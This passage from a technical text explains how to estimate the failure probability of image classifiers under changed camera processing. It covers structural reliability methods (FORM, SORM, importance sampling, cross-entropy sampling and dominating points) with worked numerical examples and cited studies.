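Accuracy on blood cells fell 13 times as far under the artificial corruptions as under different processing. The ratio means little, since "medium severity" does not correspond to any particular camera, and a milder setting would have given a smaller drop. The rankings are more informative. For blood cells, none of the three training versions that did best under different processing were among the three that did best under corruptions. For cars, the two lists had one version in common. Someone who used the corruptions to choose a classifier for a new microscope could therefore have chosen the wrong one. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the best version for blood cells averaged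 0.83, only three points above the overall average.

The two-point loss for blood cells is far smaller than the typical loss from different processing in steganalysis, which fits the argument that a strong visual pattern survives such changes better than a weak signal. But these experiments cover only part of a real change in the deployment chain. The raw data for each task came from one set-up, and Oala and colleagues say their model does not yet capture changes in the sensor or the lens. The average over 12 versions gives a failure probability for an actual deployment only if all 12 are equally likely there.

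The same team also searched directly for harmful settings. They used a differentiable version of their camera model, which let them adjust its parameters step by step to increase the classifier's error while limiting the change in the picture. Changes to the black level and the denoising harmed the blood-cell classifier most. In one comparison, changing the blur altered the pictures almost twice as much as changing the black level, but reduced accuracy by about a third less. The visible size of a change is therefore a poor measure of load, and the analyst has to run the pictures through the classifier and check the margin.

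More recent simulations cover other parts of the chain. Liu and colleagues varied exposure, sensor noise, colour, tone and the number of bits per value one at a time, adding the noise before the later processing. Exposure affected their robot networks most and the number of bits least, with little loss until only two or three bits were left. They deliberately varied noise separately from light, which isolates its effect but omits the link between them in a real camera. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) combines simulated processing with blur measured on real cameras. It tests a program that predicts image quality, so it provides no margins, but the same combination would work for a classifier.

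### Fitting the chain variables

Most chain variables can be estimated without labels, because they describe how the camera produces a picture and not what the picture shows.

| Chain variable | Source of information |
|---|---|
| Noise (a and b) | Pictures of an evenly lit grey card at several brightness levels |
| Black level | Pictures taken with the lens covered |
| Blur | Pictures of sharp edges or small points of light |
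| ISO, exposure time, aperture | Metadata in the image files |
| JPEG quality | Rounding tables in the image files |
| Demosaicing and denoising | The manufacturer's software, run on raw data |

To fit the noise, we take two pictures of the card at each brightness level and subtract one from the other, which cancels out dust and uneven lighting. Half the variance of the difference is the noise variance. If the noise variance is 109 at a mean of 100 and 409 at a mean of 400, the line through the two points has slope a = 1 and intercept b = 9, the same values as the camera above with a gain of 1.

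Unlabelled pictures from the deployment chain show how often each setting occurs in use. Areas such as clear sky can also give a rough estimate of noise, but only of what remains after processing. The analyst therefore has to recover a and b by adjusting them until simulated pictures have the same remaining noise, including its correlation between neighbouring pixels.

Some variables cannot be separated this way. A dark picture may come from a dark scene or a low gain, and Liu and colleagues point out that exposure, white balance, colour correction and the tone curve can all account for the same overall brightness. Metadata or an object of known brightness in the picture can show which is responsible. When a manufacturer keeps its denoising method secret, the analyst may have to try several plausible ones and report the range of results.

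Ideally, the scenes should be raw recordings. Oala and colleagues stress that the exact raw data cannot be recovered from a processed image, because processing discards information. It can be approximated, as Liu and colleagues did where their simulator supplied only processed images. The best check on the whole model is to photograph a few dozen of the same scenes with the deployment camera and compare the real margins with the simulated ones.

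The remaining step is to combine the variables into a joint distribution. Chabridon, Ajenjo and colleagues (2023), in *UQ and ML in Industry*, describe how engineers at the French electricity company EDF do this for power stations and wind turbines, using measurements, expert judgement and technical standards. If the variables are independent, the engineers can multiply their separate distributions. Otherwise, they join the distributions with a fitted copula, a function that describes how the variables move together, whatever the distribution of each one. The fitted distributions contain errors, especially when they come from a small sample, and these errors need a separate analysis.

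### Transforming to standard normal space

The methods for finding rare failures mostly work in standard normal space. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) lists the transformation to this space as the first step of a standard method in structural reliability. For a single continuous variable z with cumulative distribution function F, the formula is

u = Φ⁻¹(F(z)), and in reverse z = F⁻¹(Φ(u)).

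F(z) is the proportion of values at or below z, and Φ⁻¹ gives the standard normal value with the same proportion below it. If 2.3% of pictures have more blur than a given amount, that amount corresponds to u = 2. Tit and colleagues transform pixel noise in the same way. For example, they write an error that is uniform between −ε and ε as ε(2Φ(u) − 1).

For a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to u = (z − μ)/σ. In the invented example, strength is 4 + 0.8u₁ and load is 1 + 0.6u₂, which gives the same margin as before:

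g(u) = (4 + 0.8u₁) − (1 + 0.6u₂) = 3 + 0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂.

Other distributions turn the straight failure boundary into a curve. Suppose the load is lognormal with the same mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.6. It is then never negative and occasionally very large. The margin becomes about 4 + 0.8u₁ − 0.857 exp(0.555u₂), and numerical integration gives a failure probability of 0.0058 instead of 0.00135. The means, standard deviations and independence are unchanged, so the fourfold increase comes entirely from the load's longer tail.

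A variable with only a few possible values, such as JPEG quality, makes the margin jump as u changes. Calculating the failure probability separately for each value is simpler. If 70% of pictures have quality 90 and 30% have quality 75, the overall failure probability is 0.7 times the probability at quality 90 plus 0.3 times the probability at quality 75.

Dependent variables need a further step. The Rosenblatt transformation takes them in order and uses the distribution of each one given those before it:

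u₁ = Φ⁻¹(F₁(z₁)), u₂ = Φ⁻¹(F₂(z₂ | z₁)), and so on.

This suits a camera well, because the light in the scene largely determines the gain and exposure time, and exposure time affects blur. The inverse transformation can be used to generate samples. *Sensitivity to statistical estimation uncertainties and probabilistic model identification* (Surget, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2022) uses it to draw from a distribution estimated from a limited number of measurements.

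The Nataf transformation needs less information. It converts each variable to a normal one separately, assumes the results are jointly normal, and removes their correlation. In the invented example with a correlation of −0.5, strength is still 4 + 0.8u₁, but the load becomes 1 + 0.6(−0.5u₁ + 0.866u₂). The margin is therefore 3 + 1.1u₁ − 0.52u₂. Its standard deviation is 1.22, so β is 2.47, as in the earlier table.

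The Nataf transformation assumes joint normality, which can lead to missed failures when extreme conditions occur together more often than the assumption implies. Suppose that heavy noise and heavy blur each affect 1% of pictures, and that their correlation after conversion to normal variables is 0.5. The transformation then implies that both occur together in about 0.13% of pictures. But if both occur in exactly the same very dark scenes, they occur together in 1% of pictures, nearly eight times as often.

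## First estimates: plain simulation and the nearest failure point

Once the chain variables have distributions, plain Monte Carlo simulation is the most direct way to estimate a failure probability. It imitates use by drawing scenes and conditions at random, running the classifier and counting its errors. It works with any classifier and any camera model but is slow when failures are rare, so structural engineers often search for the most likely failure instead and estimate the probability from its distance to the origin of standard normal space. None of the classifier experiments in this section tests a real change of acquisition chain, because they either add random noise to single pictures or use test data from the same source as the training data.

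### Counting failures

Each run draws a labelled scene r and chain variables z, makes the picture h(r, z), classifies it, and records a 1 if the margin is zero or less and a 0 otherwise. The average of the N records is the estimate of the failure probability p. A single record has variance p(1 − p), so the average of N independent records has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

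relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

For a relative error of 10%, N must be 100(1 − p)/p. The invented example, with p = 0.00135, needs about 74,000 runs, and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ needs 100 million. *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (Konakli and Sudret, 2016) gives the rule of thumb that a probability of 10⁻ᵏ needs more than 10ᵏ⁺² runs. In each case, the simulation must produce about 100 failures. The number of random variables does not appear in the formula, so five chain variables and 150,000 noisy pixel values need the same number of runs for the same p.

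A computer that classifies 1,000 pictures per second would need about 28 hours for 100 million runs. That may be acceptable for estimating one population probability, but estimating 1,000 local probabilities of that size would take more than three years. A shorter simulation with no failures gives an upper limit on p. If p were 3/N, the chance of seeing no failure in N runs would be about 5%, so 3,000 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that p is below 0.1%.

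The formula also assumes that every run draws a new scene. Labelled scenes are usually scarcer than computer time, so an analyst might run 100 scenes under 740 sets of conditions each. In the invented example, this would raise the relative error from 10% to about 95%, because a few weak inputs cause most of the failures and a sample of 100 may contain several of them or none. Even if the analyst knew the local failure probability of each sampled scene exactly, reducing the error to 10% would require about 9,000 scenes.

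### Searching for the nearest failure

The first-order reliability method (FORM) estimates the failure probability without counting simulated failures. It finds the design point, which is the failure point nearest the origin in standard normal space, and treats the failure boundary as flat there. The estimate is then Φ(−β), where β is the distance from the origin to the design point and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. According to *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023), FORM and its second-order extension are perhaps still the most important results behind modern engineering design codes.

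The usual search carries the names of Hasofer, Lind, Rackwitz and Fiessler. At the current point uₖ, it computes the margin g and its gradient ∇g, the vector of slopes in each direction. It then treats the margin as linear, which makes the estimated boundary flat, and moves to the point of that boundary nearest the origin:

uₖ₊₁ = [(∇g(uₖ)·uₖ − g(uₖ)) / ‖∇g(uₖ)‖²] ∇g(uₖ).

The search usually starts at the origin and stops when a step hardly moves the point. In the invented example, the margin is 3 + 0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂, so the gradient is (0.8, −0.6) everywhere and has length 1. The first step reaches the design point, −3 × (0.8, −0.6) = (−2.4, 1.8). The estimate Φ(−3) is exact because the boundary is straight.

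When the load is lognormal, the margin is 4 + 0.8u₁ − 0.857 exp(0.555u₂), and finding the nearest failure point takes several steps because the margin's slope changes with u₂.

| Step | u₁ | u₂ | Distance from origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.90 | 1.73 | 3.377 |
| 2 | −1.44 | 2.22 | 2.649 |
| 3 | −1.13 | 2.32 | 2.578 |
| 4 | −1.09 | 2.33 | 2.576 |
| 5 | −1.08 | 2.34 | 2.576 |

FORM therefore gives Φ(−2.576), or 0.0050, compared with 0.0058 from numerical integration. Tit and colleagues count each gradient as two calls to the network, so these five steps would take about 15 calls, while plain simulation would need about 17,000 for a relative error of 10%. The search can be just as quick on ordinary engineering problems. In two examples from *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), it took six iterations to estimate a failure probability of 0.003 and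 seven to estimate one of 0.00018. Unlike simulation, FORM provides no measure of its own error.

The design point also shows which variable matters most. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* describes importance factors, which are calculated from the direction of the design point. Squaring each coordinate and dividing by β² gives that variable's share of the variance of the linearised margin. In the invented example, the shares are 2.4²/9 = 64% for strength and 1.8²/9 = 36% for load. Fixing the load at its mean would raise β to 3/0.8 = 3.75, and fixing strength at its mean would raise it to 3/0.6 = 5. With the lognormal load, the shares become 17% for strength and 83% for load. Strength and load both equal 3.14 at that design point, so the most likely failure is a slightly weak input under an exceptionally heavy load.

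In a real imaging chain, the design point is a set of camera conditions, so the analyst can simulate the picture they would produce and look at it. If the design point combines a gain and an exposure time that the camera never uses together, the fitted distribution is wrong, and the failure probability probably is too.

The gradient has to pass through the camera model as well as the classifier. JPEG rounding makes this difficult because a small change in a coefficient usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the computed slope is zero. The analyst can instead change each chain variable by a modest amount and rerun the classifier, which takes 11 runs per step with ten variables.

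Scenes have no obvious transformation to standard normal space, so FORM is easiest to apply to one scene at a time. The analyst should then average the local failure probabilities, because averaging the local indices (β) can greatly understate the failure rate. In the invented example, the average failure probability is 0.00135, but the local β averages 5 over all inputs, which would give Φ(−5), or about 0.0000003.

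*Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) stresses that β is invariant. It depends only on where the failure boundary lies, so computing the margin from predicted probabilities instead of raw scores leaves β unchanged. A simpler index, the mean margin divided by its standard deviation, depends on such choices. It also does not reflect changes in the tail, so it is still 3 for the lognormal load.

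### Correcting for curvature

The second-order reliability method (SORM) replaces the flat surface by a curved one. The boundary has d − 1 principal curvatures at the design point when there are d variables. Let κᵢ be positive where the boundary bends away from the origin and negative where it bends around it. The correction is then

p ≈ Φ(−β) / √[(1 + βκ₁)(1 + βκ₂) … (1 + βκ_d₋₁)].

With the lognormal load there is only one curvature, −0.088. The term under the root is 1 − 2.576 × 0.088 = 0.77, so the correction raises the estimate from 0.0050 to 0.0057 and removes most of the error. The correction becomes exact only as β grows, and it fails if any term under the root is zero or negative.

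SORM needs second derivatives of the margin. There are 15 distinct ones for five chain variables, but more than 300,000 for the pixels of an MNIST digit. Many neural networks are also piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of pictures into regions and compute a linear function within each. Their second derivatives with respect to the pixels are zero inside every region, so SORM with pixel noise adds no correction, even if the boundary bends sharply where two regions meet.

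### The smallest change that alters the decision

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Finding the smallest such change is almost the same task as finding the design point. If independent normal noise of standard deviation σ affects every pixel, a disturbance e corresponds to u = e/σ in standard normal space, so the smallest disturbance that causes an error has length βσ. With chain variables, β measures how unusual the least unusual conditions that cause an error are, and those conditions may change the picture a great deal.

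Conversely, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a linear classifier's error rate under noise determines the distance to the nearest error. An error rate of 1% corresponds to β = 2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away.

Ford and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave like linear classifiers. For each picture, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then used a gradient-based attack to look for the nearest error. For networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, most of the distances were close to those predicted for a linear classifier. Of these networks, a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. An MNIST network trained the same way did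 not fit the linear model.

Agreement in distance is weaker than agreement in probability, because Φ(−β) falls so steeply. Two of the pictures that Ford and colleagues show in detail illustrate the difference:

- A photograph of a panda was misclassified as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08. The attack found a "poodle" error at distance 0.189, so β is about 2.4 and FORM would give 0.9%, nine times too much. Another attack found a different wrong class at distance 0.024, for which FORM would give 38%.
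- A CIFAR-10 picture was misclassified as a frog in 0.21% of noisy copies with σ = 0.04. The attack found an error at distance 0.159, for which FORM would give 0.0035%, or 60 times too little. The distance that the paper predicts from the error rate fits 2.1% better than 0.21%, and in that case the gap would be ten times wider.

Existing attack software can do the search for FORM, and the package from Thales offers this option, according to its Ecosyste.ms entry. But an attack may find an error that is farther away than the nearest one, which makes β too large and the estimated failure probability too small. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that an earlier version of its attack found changes up to 9% smaller than those found by two established attacks, and that the established attacks sometimes grossly overestimate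 the distance. If the true β is 5 and the search returns 5.45, which is 9% too large, the estimated failure probability is 11 times too small.

Some classifiers also have gradients close to zero near ordinary inputs, which stops a gradient search without making errors rarer. Ford and colleagues found that several supposed defences against attack worked this way and made no difference under random noise. A short simulation with stronger noise can therefore check the search. If the search finds β = 5 at the expected noise level, a flat boundary implies a failure probability of 1% when the noise is 2.15 times as strong (5/2.33). Estimating that probability to within 10% takes about 10,000 runs. If many more than 1% of the runs fail, this suggests that the search missed something or that the boundary is curved.

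### Several nearest failures

A classifier may fail in several ways that are almost equally likely. For example, a picture can be too dark or too bright, and each case has its own design point. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, analyses the margin β²/2 − u₁u₂, which is negative when both variables are large and have the same sign. Its two design points are on opposite sides of the origin, at distance β from it. For β = 3, the exact failure probability is 0.0020. FORM gives 0.00135 with one design point and 0.0027 when the contributions of both are added. SORM divides each contribution by √2 because both boundaries bend away from the origin, which gives a total of 0.0019, close to the exact value.

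Adding contributions helps only if the search has found every important design point. Breitung advises starting it from several places, and one of his piecewise-linear examples shows why, though he designed it to test a different method. The margin is the smaller of two functions:

- 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond;
- 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond.

The first reaches zero at u₁ = 4 and the second at u₂ = 5. A search started at the origin overshoots to u₁ = 8.5, where the slope is steeper, and then returns to u₁ = 4, the correct answer. A search started at (0, 1.5) moves to u₂ = 2.3 and then stops at u₂ = 5. This second search gives a failure probability 110 times smaller than the first search does, and nothing at the point where it stops reveals the error.

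Neural networks can be searched more systematically. Bai, Huang and colleagues locate the several points that contribute most to the failure probability by solving a sequence of mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables can take only whole values. In a piecewise-linear network, the whole-number variables can record which linear piece applies, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the size of the network.

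### Many dimensions

FORM's most serious limitation appears with many random variables. Suppose a classifier works inside a sphere of radius 5 around the origin and fails outside it. Every point on the sphere is a design point, so β is 5 and FORM estimates the failure probability as Φ(−5), or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The true failure probability is the chance that a random point lies more than 5 from the origin, which depends strongly on the number of variables.

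| Number of variables | True failure probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000004 |
| 5 | 0.00014 |
| 10 | 0.0053 |
| 784 | practically 1 |

In 784 dimensions, the length of a random standard normal vector is nearly always between 26 and 30, so almost every point lies in a thin shell far outside the sphere. Probability density is highest at the origin, but the region around it has so little volume that it contains almost no probability. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) reports that Katafygiotis and Zuev called this shell an "important ring" and questioned the significance of the design point in strongly nonlinear problems.

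Because every failure lies at least β = 5 from the origin, the failure probability has an upper limit, which the table also gives. Without more information about the boundary, the probability could be anywhere from almost zero to that limit.

FORM is exact for a linear classifier, whether the input has 784 pixels or 150,528, because the boundary is flat. But when a boundary is curved, curvatures too small to notice can add up over many dimensions. Suppose β is 3 and each of the 783 curvatures is −0.001, so that the boundary bends very slightly around the origin. SORM then multiplies the failure probability by 3.2. If each curvature is +0.001 instead, SORM divides the probability by 3.2. Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices in which the boundary looked flat, but such slices could not reveal curvatures this small.

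FORM therefore suits a camera model with a few chain variables, plus one for sensor noise, better than it suits independent noise on every pixel. On networks with pixel noise, *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* compares FORM and SORM with sampling methods that use the design point only as a starting place.

### Conservative bounds

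An analyst who cannot trust the shape of the boundary or the tail of the distribution may prefer an upper bound on the failure probability. Concentration inequalities provide one by limiting how often a random quantity can be far from its mean. They are easy to apply to a linear classifier with margin w·x + b. If the inputs have mean m and covariance matrix C, the margin has mean μ = w·m + b and variance s² = wᵀCw. For any distribution with these values and a positive μ,

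P(margin ≤ 0) ≤ s²/(s² + μ²).

With μ = 3 and s = 1, as in the invented example, the bound is 10%, or 74 times the true value under normal distributions. It also holds for the lognormal load and any other case with the same mean and variance. *Tight Bounds for the Expected Risk of Linear Classifiers* (Honorio and Jaakkola, 2014) gives a simple proof that a bound of this kind is tight, so only further assumptions can improve it. The paper also derives an exponential bound for sub-Gaussian data, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. If the margin's tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation s, the standard bound is exp(−μ²/(2s²)), or 1.1% here. A lognormal load would violate that condition.

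In *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (European Safety and Reliability Conference, 2023), Günther and Liggesmeyer mention concentration inequalities as the general approach but point out that these can require an infeasible number of tests. They use the inequalities only as a starting point, and their own results rely on the stronger assumption that the classifier's scores for one class are normally distributed.

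For a class that should receive positive scores, their basic estimate is Φ(−μ/s), where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on labelled test data. A small test set may give too high a mean or too low a standard deviation, so they use a cautious lower limit for the mean and upper limit for the standard deviation, then add the probability that either limit is wrong. More cautious limits make that probability smaller but the rest of the bound larger, so they choose the limits that give the lowest total.

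They tested the method with linear classifiers on simulated data and on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, using 683 cases with nine measurements each.

| Test | Observed error | Normal estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 150 test points | 6.0% | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| Simulated, 300 test points | 5.3% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Malignant tumours called benign | 4.5% | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Benign tumours called malignant | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.4% |

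In the first three rows, the normal estimate is below the observed error and the upper bound is above it. The bound in the last row looks equally safe, but the scores of benign tumours failed a test for normality, and Günther and Liggesmeyer regard that bound as unreliable. In a separate simulation with normally distributed scores, the bound was too low in about six cases in a million. It is still an estimate without a mathematical guarantee, because Günther and Liggesmeyer replace one expected value in the derivation with its observed value.

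The bound is still conservative when failures are rare. With 300 labelled margins, a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, it is about 0.8%, six times the failure probability in the invented example. For a new camera, the margins would have to come from the deployment chain, since margins from the training chain contain no information about the load. They would also have to be independent, and successive pictures from one camera often are not. *Single-Valued Risk Estimation for Segmentation and Regression Software with Dependent Data* (Günther, Vollmer and Liggesmeyer, 2025) drops the independence assumption and derives a single upper bound for programs that outline objects or predict numbers.

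## Importance sampling around the nearest failures

In plain simulation, the classifier gets nearly all the sampled pictures right. Importance sampling instead draws from a distribution in which failures are common, and weights each failure to correct for the change. The design point is a natural centre for that distribution. The experiments below on image classifiers add random noise to single inputs, and the others use test functions, telescope measurements, a simulated car and small language models. None of them involves a real change of acquisition chain.

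### Weights and the number of runs

Let f be the true density of the random variables and q the density from which the analyst draws. A draw u that causes a failure counts as

w(u) = f(u)/q(u),

and any other draw counts as 0. The average of these records estimates the failure probability p, because integrating w(u)q(u) over the failure region gives the same result as integrating f(u). This holds for every q that covers the whole failure region, so the choice of q affects only how many runs the analyst needs. An ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to f. Every weight would then equal p and one run would be enough, but constructing this q requires knowing p.

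The usual substitute is a standard normal distribution centred on the design point u*, which gives each draw u a weight of exp(β²/2 − u·u*). In the invented example, strength and load both equal 2.08 at the design point. The analyst therefore draws both with a mean of 2.08, instead of 4 for strength and 1 for load, and keeps the standard deviations at 0.8 and 0.6. Half of the draws now fail. A draw with strength 1.5 and load 2.5 has a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.00055, because that combination is about 1,800 times as common among the new draws as in use. The failures have an average weight of 0.0027, and since they make up half of the draws, the failure probability is half of that, 0.00135.

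To find the gain, let v be the coordinate along the line from the origin to the design point. The classifier fails when v ≥ β, and the weight is exp(β²/2 − βv). The second moment of one record, which is the average of its square under q, equals the average of w over the failures under f:

∫ exp(β²/2 − βv) φ(v) dv = e^(β²) ∫ φ(v + β) dv = e^(β²) Φ(−2β), with both integrals from β to infinity,

where φ is the standard normal density. For β = 3, the second moment is 8.0 × 10⁻⁶, or 4.39 times p². Subtracting 1 gives 3.39, the squared relative error of a single run. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 3.39/0.01, or about 340 runs. The gain increases as failures become rarer.

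| β | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 4,300 runs | 230 runs |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 74,000 runs | 340 runs |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 3.2 million runs | 450 runs |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 350 million runs | 570 runs |

Importance sampling also corrects FORM's error when the boundary is curved. With the lognormal load, FORM estimates the failure probability as 0.0050. The estimate from draws around the same design point converges to the true value of 0.0058, and about 330 draws are enough for a relative error of 10%.

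Real scenes do not come from a normal distribution that the analyst can shift, so she can either treat one scene at a time and shift only the chain variables, or also draw weak scenes more often. Suppose she takes half of her draws from the tenth of the labelled scenes with the smallest margins under the training chain, and half from the rest. Each draw from the first group gets an extra weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each draw from the second gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Drawing weak scenes more often saves computer time but adds no new scenes, so a collection with too few weak scenes is still inadequate.

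### Using an attack to find the centre

Tit and Furon (2024) use adversarial attacks to guide the sampling in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*. For noise on a single picture, the simplest form of attack-guided sampling has four steps:

1. Choose a correctly classified picture and a noise distribution, and transform the noise to standard normal space.
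2. Run an attack that looks for the smallest change that makes the network fail, and convert that change to a point u*.
3. Draw noise from a normal distribution centred on u*, add it to the picture and classify the result.
4. Average the weights of the failures, counting every other draw as 0.

The Thales package offers the same sequence and can repeat the estimate to measure its variance, according to its Ecosyste.ms entry.

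Tit and Furon compared their method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy sampling on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and reported accurate estimates for various networks. The method fails on data of ImageNet's size, and they acknowledge that it also depends on how effective the attack is.

In the earlier example, an attack returned a failure at distance 5.45 when the nearest failure was at distance 5, which made FORM's estimate 11 times too small. If both points lie on a flat boundary, importance sampling centred on the attack's point still converges to the right answer, but it needs about 73,500 runs instead of 570. This is because the centre is 2.17 to one side of the nearest failure, and a sideways error of t multiplies the second moment by e^(t²). If the centre were in the right direction but 9% too far out, about 610 runs would be enough.

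Small sideways errors add up over many pixels. An error of 0.1 in each of the 784 coordinates of an MNIST digit gives t² = 7.84 and multiplies the second moment by about 2,500. The same error in each of the 150,528 values of a colour photograph gives t² = 1,505, and no feasible number of runs could make up for the resulting increase in the second moment. A camera model with ten chain variables largely avoids this problem because ten errors of 0.1 multiply the second moment by only 1.1.

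A second attack of a different kind can check the first. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* describes one that solves exactly for the smallest harmful change within one linear region of the network, then moves to another region, instead of following gradients towards the boundary. An earlier version could handle only about 10,000 neurons, but the improved one works on standard CIFAR-10 networks.

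### Cross-entropy sampling

Cross-entropy sampling works without an attack or gradients. The analyst chooses a family of distributions, such as all normal distributions, and uses cross-entropy to find the member closest to the ideal distribution, which produces only failures. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains that failures are too rare at the start to fit a distribution to them, so the search begins with a more common event and makes it rarer in stages.

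In the invented example, with the spread of the normal distribution fixed, the search could begin with ordinary draws and keep the 10% of them with the smallest margins, all below 1.72. Their mean is 1.75 from the origin, in the direction of the design point. If the analyst centres the distribution there, about 11% of the next draws are failures. The weighted mean of those failures is 3.28 from the origin, and sampling around it takes about 340 runs, as many as sampling around the design point.

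The estimate depends on whether the chosen family of distributions suits the failure region. If there are two separate failure regions, a single normal distribution may be concentrated on one and almost never produce a draw in the other.

### When the sampling misses a failure region

Suppose a standard normal variable u describes a picture's exposure, and the classifier fails when the picture is too dark (u is at least 3) or too bright (u is at most −3). The failure probability is 0.0027. An analyst who knows only about the failures on dark pictures centres the draws on u = 3. After 340 runs, her estimate is about 0.00135, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of 10%.

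She cannot detect the mistake from her results. Only one draw in a billion falls at −3 or below, so she will almost certainly never see one. Such a draw would have a weight of at least 730,000, which keeps the method correct on average over an enormous number of runs. Reducing the true relative error to 10% would take 56 billion runs, compared with 37,000 for plain simulation. Repeating the estimate does not help, because every repetition uses the same centre.

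Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two failure regions on opposite sides of the origin, where the sampler misses one that is up to three times as far away as the other. As both regions move farther from the origin, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error computed from the draws is very likely to grow only polynomially. Some missed regions are too improbable to matter in practice. If the known region is at distance 3 and the missed one is at distance 6, the missed region contributes less than a millionth of the failure probability.

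Arief and colleagues also showed the effect on an artificial problem with two variables and two important failure regions. Cross-entropy sampling with a single normal distribution found only one of the regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, yet its apparent relative error was below 5% in most cases. They define relative error as the variance divided by the squared mean, so a value below 5% means a standard deviation below about 22% of the estimate. In those cases, the true probability was more than four apparent standard deviations above the estimate. A mixture of two normal distributions gave good results, but an analyst seldom knows the number of regions in advance. Splitting, which approaches a rare failure through a series of more frequent events, gave estimates 30–40% too low.

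A simple precaution is to make one draw in ten from the original distribution, which prevents any weight from exceeding 10. In the exposure example, 20,000 runs would then include 2,000 ordinary ones, which would have a 93% chance of producing at least one failure among the bright pictures. That failure would have a weight of nearly 10, while failures among the dark pictures would have weights of about 0.012 or less. The estimate would still be rough, but the analyst would see the apparent error jump. But 2,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly miss a failure region with a probability of one in a million.

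### Finding every important region

A more thorough remedy is to search for every region before sampling. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, do this in the following way, described here in standard normal space:

1. Find the failure nearest the origin.
2. Take the plane through that point perpendicular to the line from the origin, and exclude everything on or beyond it.
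3. Find the nearest failure in the remaining space, and exclude everything on or beyond its plane as well.
4. Repeat until the remaining space contains no failures.

The resulting points are called dominating points. The analyst draws from an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point, and weights each draw by the original density divided by the mixture density. In the exposure example, the search finds 3 and −3. The analyst then needs about 340 runs, divided between the two centres, to estimate the full failure probability of 0.0027 with a relative error of 10%.

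A convex failure region needs only one dominating point. If the failure region is everything outside a sphere around the origin, the search never ends, because each plane touches the sphere at a single point and leaves the rest of its surface uncovered. Bai and colleagues avoid this by restricting the method to piecewise-linear models, whose failure regions consist of finitely many convex pieces. These models include networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, and random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees.

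Each search solves one of the mixed-integer programs described earlier. For a network, the integer variables record whether each ReLU unit's output is positive, and for a forest, they record which side of each split an input falls on. Bai and colleagues prove that the squared relative error of a single run grows at most polynomially as the threshold for failure rises, if the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. Their proof requires failures to remain possible however high the threshold is. A forest's output cannot exceed its largest leaf value, so the proof does not strictly apply to forests, and the support for using the method on them is experimental.

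The most realistic experiment used data from MAGIC, a telescope that records flashes of light in the atmosphere. The task was to distinguish flashes caused by gamma rays from those caused by cosmic rays, using ten measurements of each image. A forest of ten trees was right on 85.6% of the test data, and a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on 87%. Bai and colleagues chose one test case that both models classified correctly and added normal noise to its measurements. The search found 53 dominating points for the forest and 217 for the network. With 50,000 draws for each noise level, the confidence intervals were narrow.

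Bai and colleagues take the narrow intervals as a sign of accuracy, which is reasonable only because the search was exhaustive. Sampling that missed a region could have produced equally narrow intervals. The network was also tiny compared with those used for image recognition. A camera model would add difficulties, because brightness curves are not piecewise linear and JPEG rounding introduces jumps.

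### An estimate that is deliberately too high

Deep-PrAE, a method by Arief and colleagues, treats the system as a black box and aims for an upper bound on its failure probability. It searches a small network that imitates the system's failure region, rather than the system itself. Because an error in the imitation could make the search miss a real failure, the method adjusts the network until errors can only make the imitated failure region too large.

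This adjustment assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a set of conditions causes a failure, making any of the variables more extreme will also cause one. Suppose the variables are blur and noise, and a picture with blur 2 and noise 3 is still classified correctly. Under the assumption, every combination with blur up to 2 and noise up to 3 is also safe. Each successful run therefore establishes a safe rectangle, and together these rectangles form a larger safe region.

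In the first stage, the analyst collects successful and failed runs by any method, such as cross-entropy sampling, and trains a small ReLU network to separate them. She then moves the network's threshold until every condition it classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles. In the second stage, she finds the dominating points of the network's failure region and estimates the probability of that region by importance sampling. Because the region contains every real failure, the estimate is an upper bound on the real failure probability, apart from sampling error.

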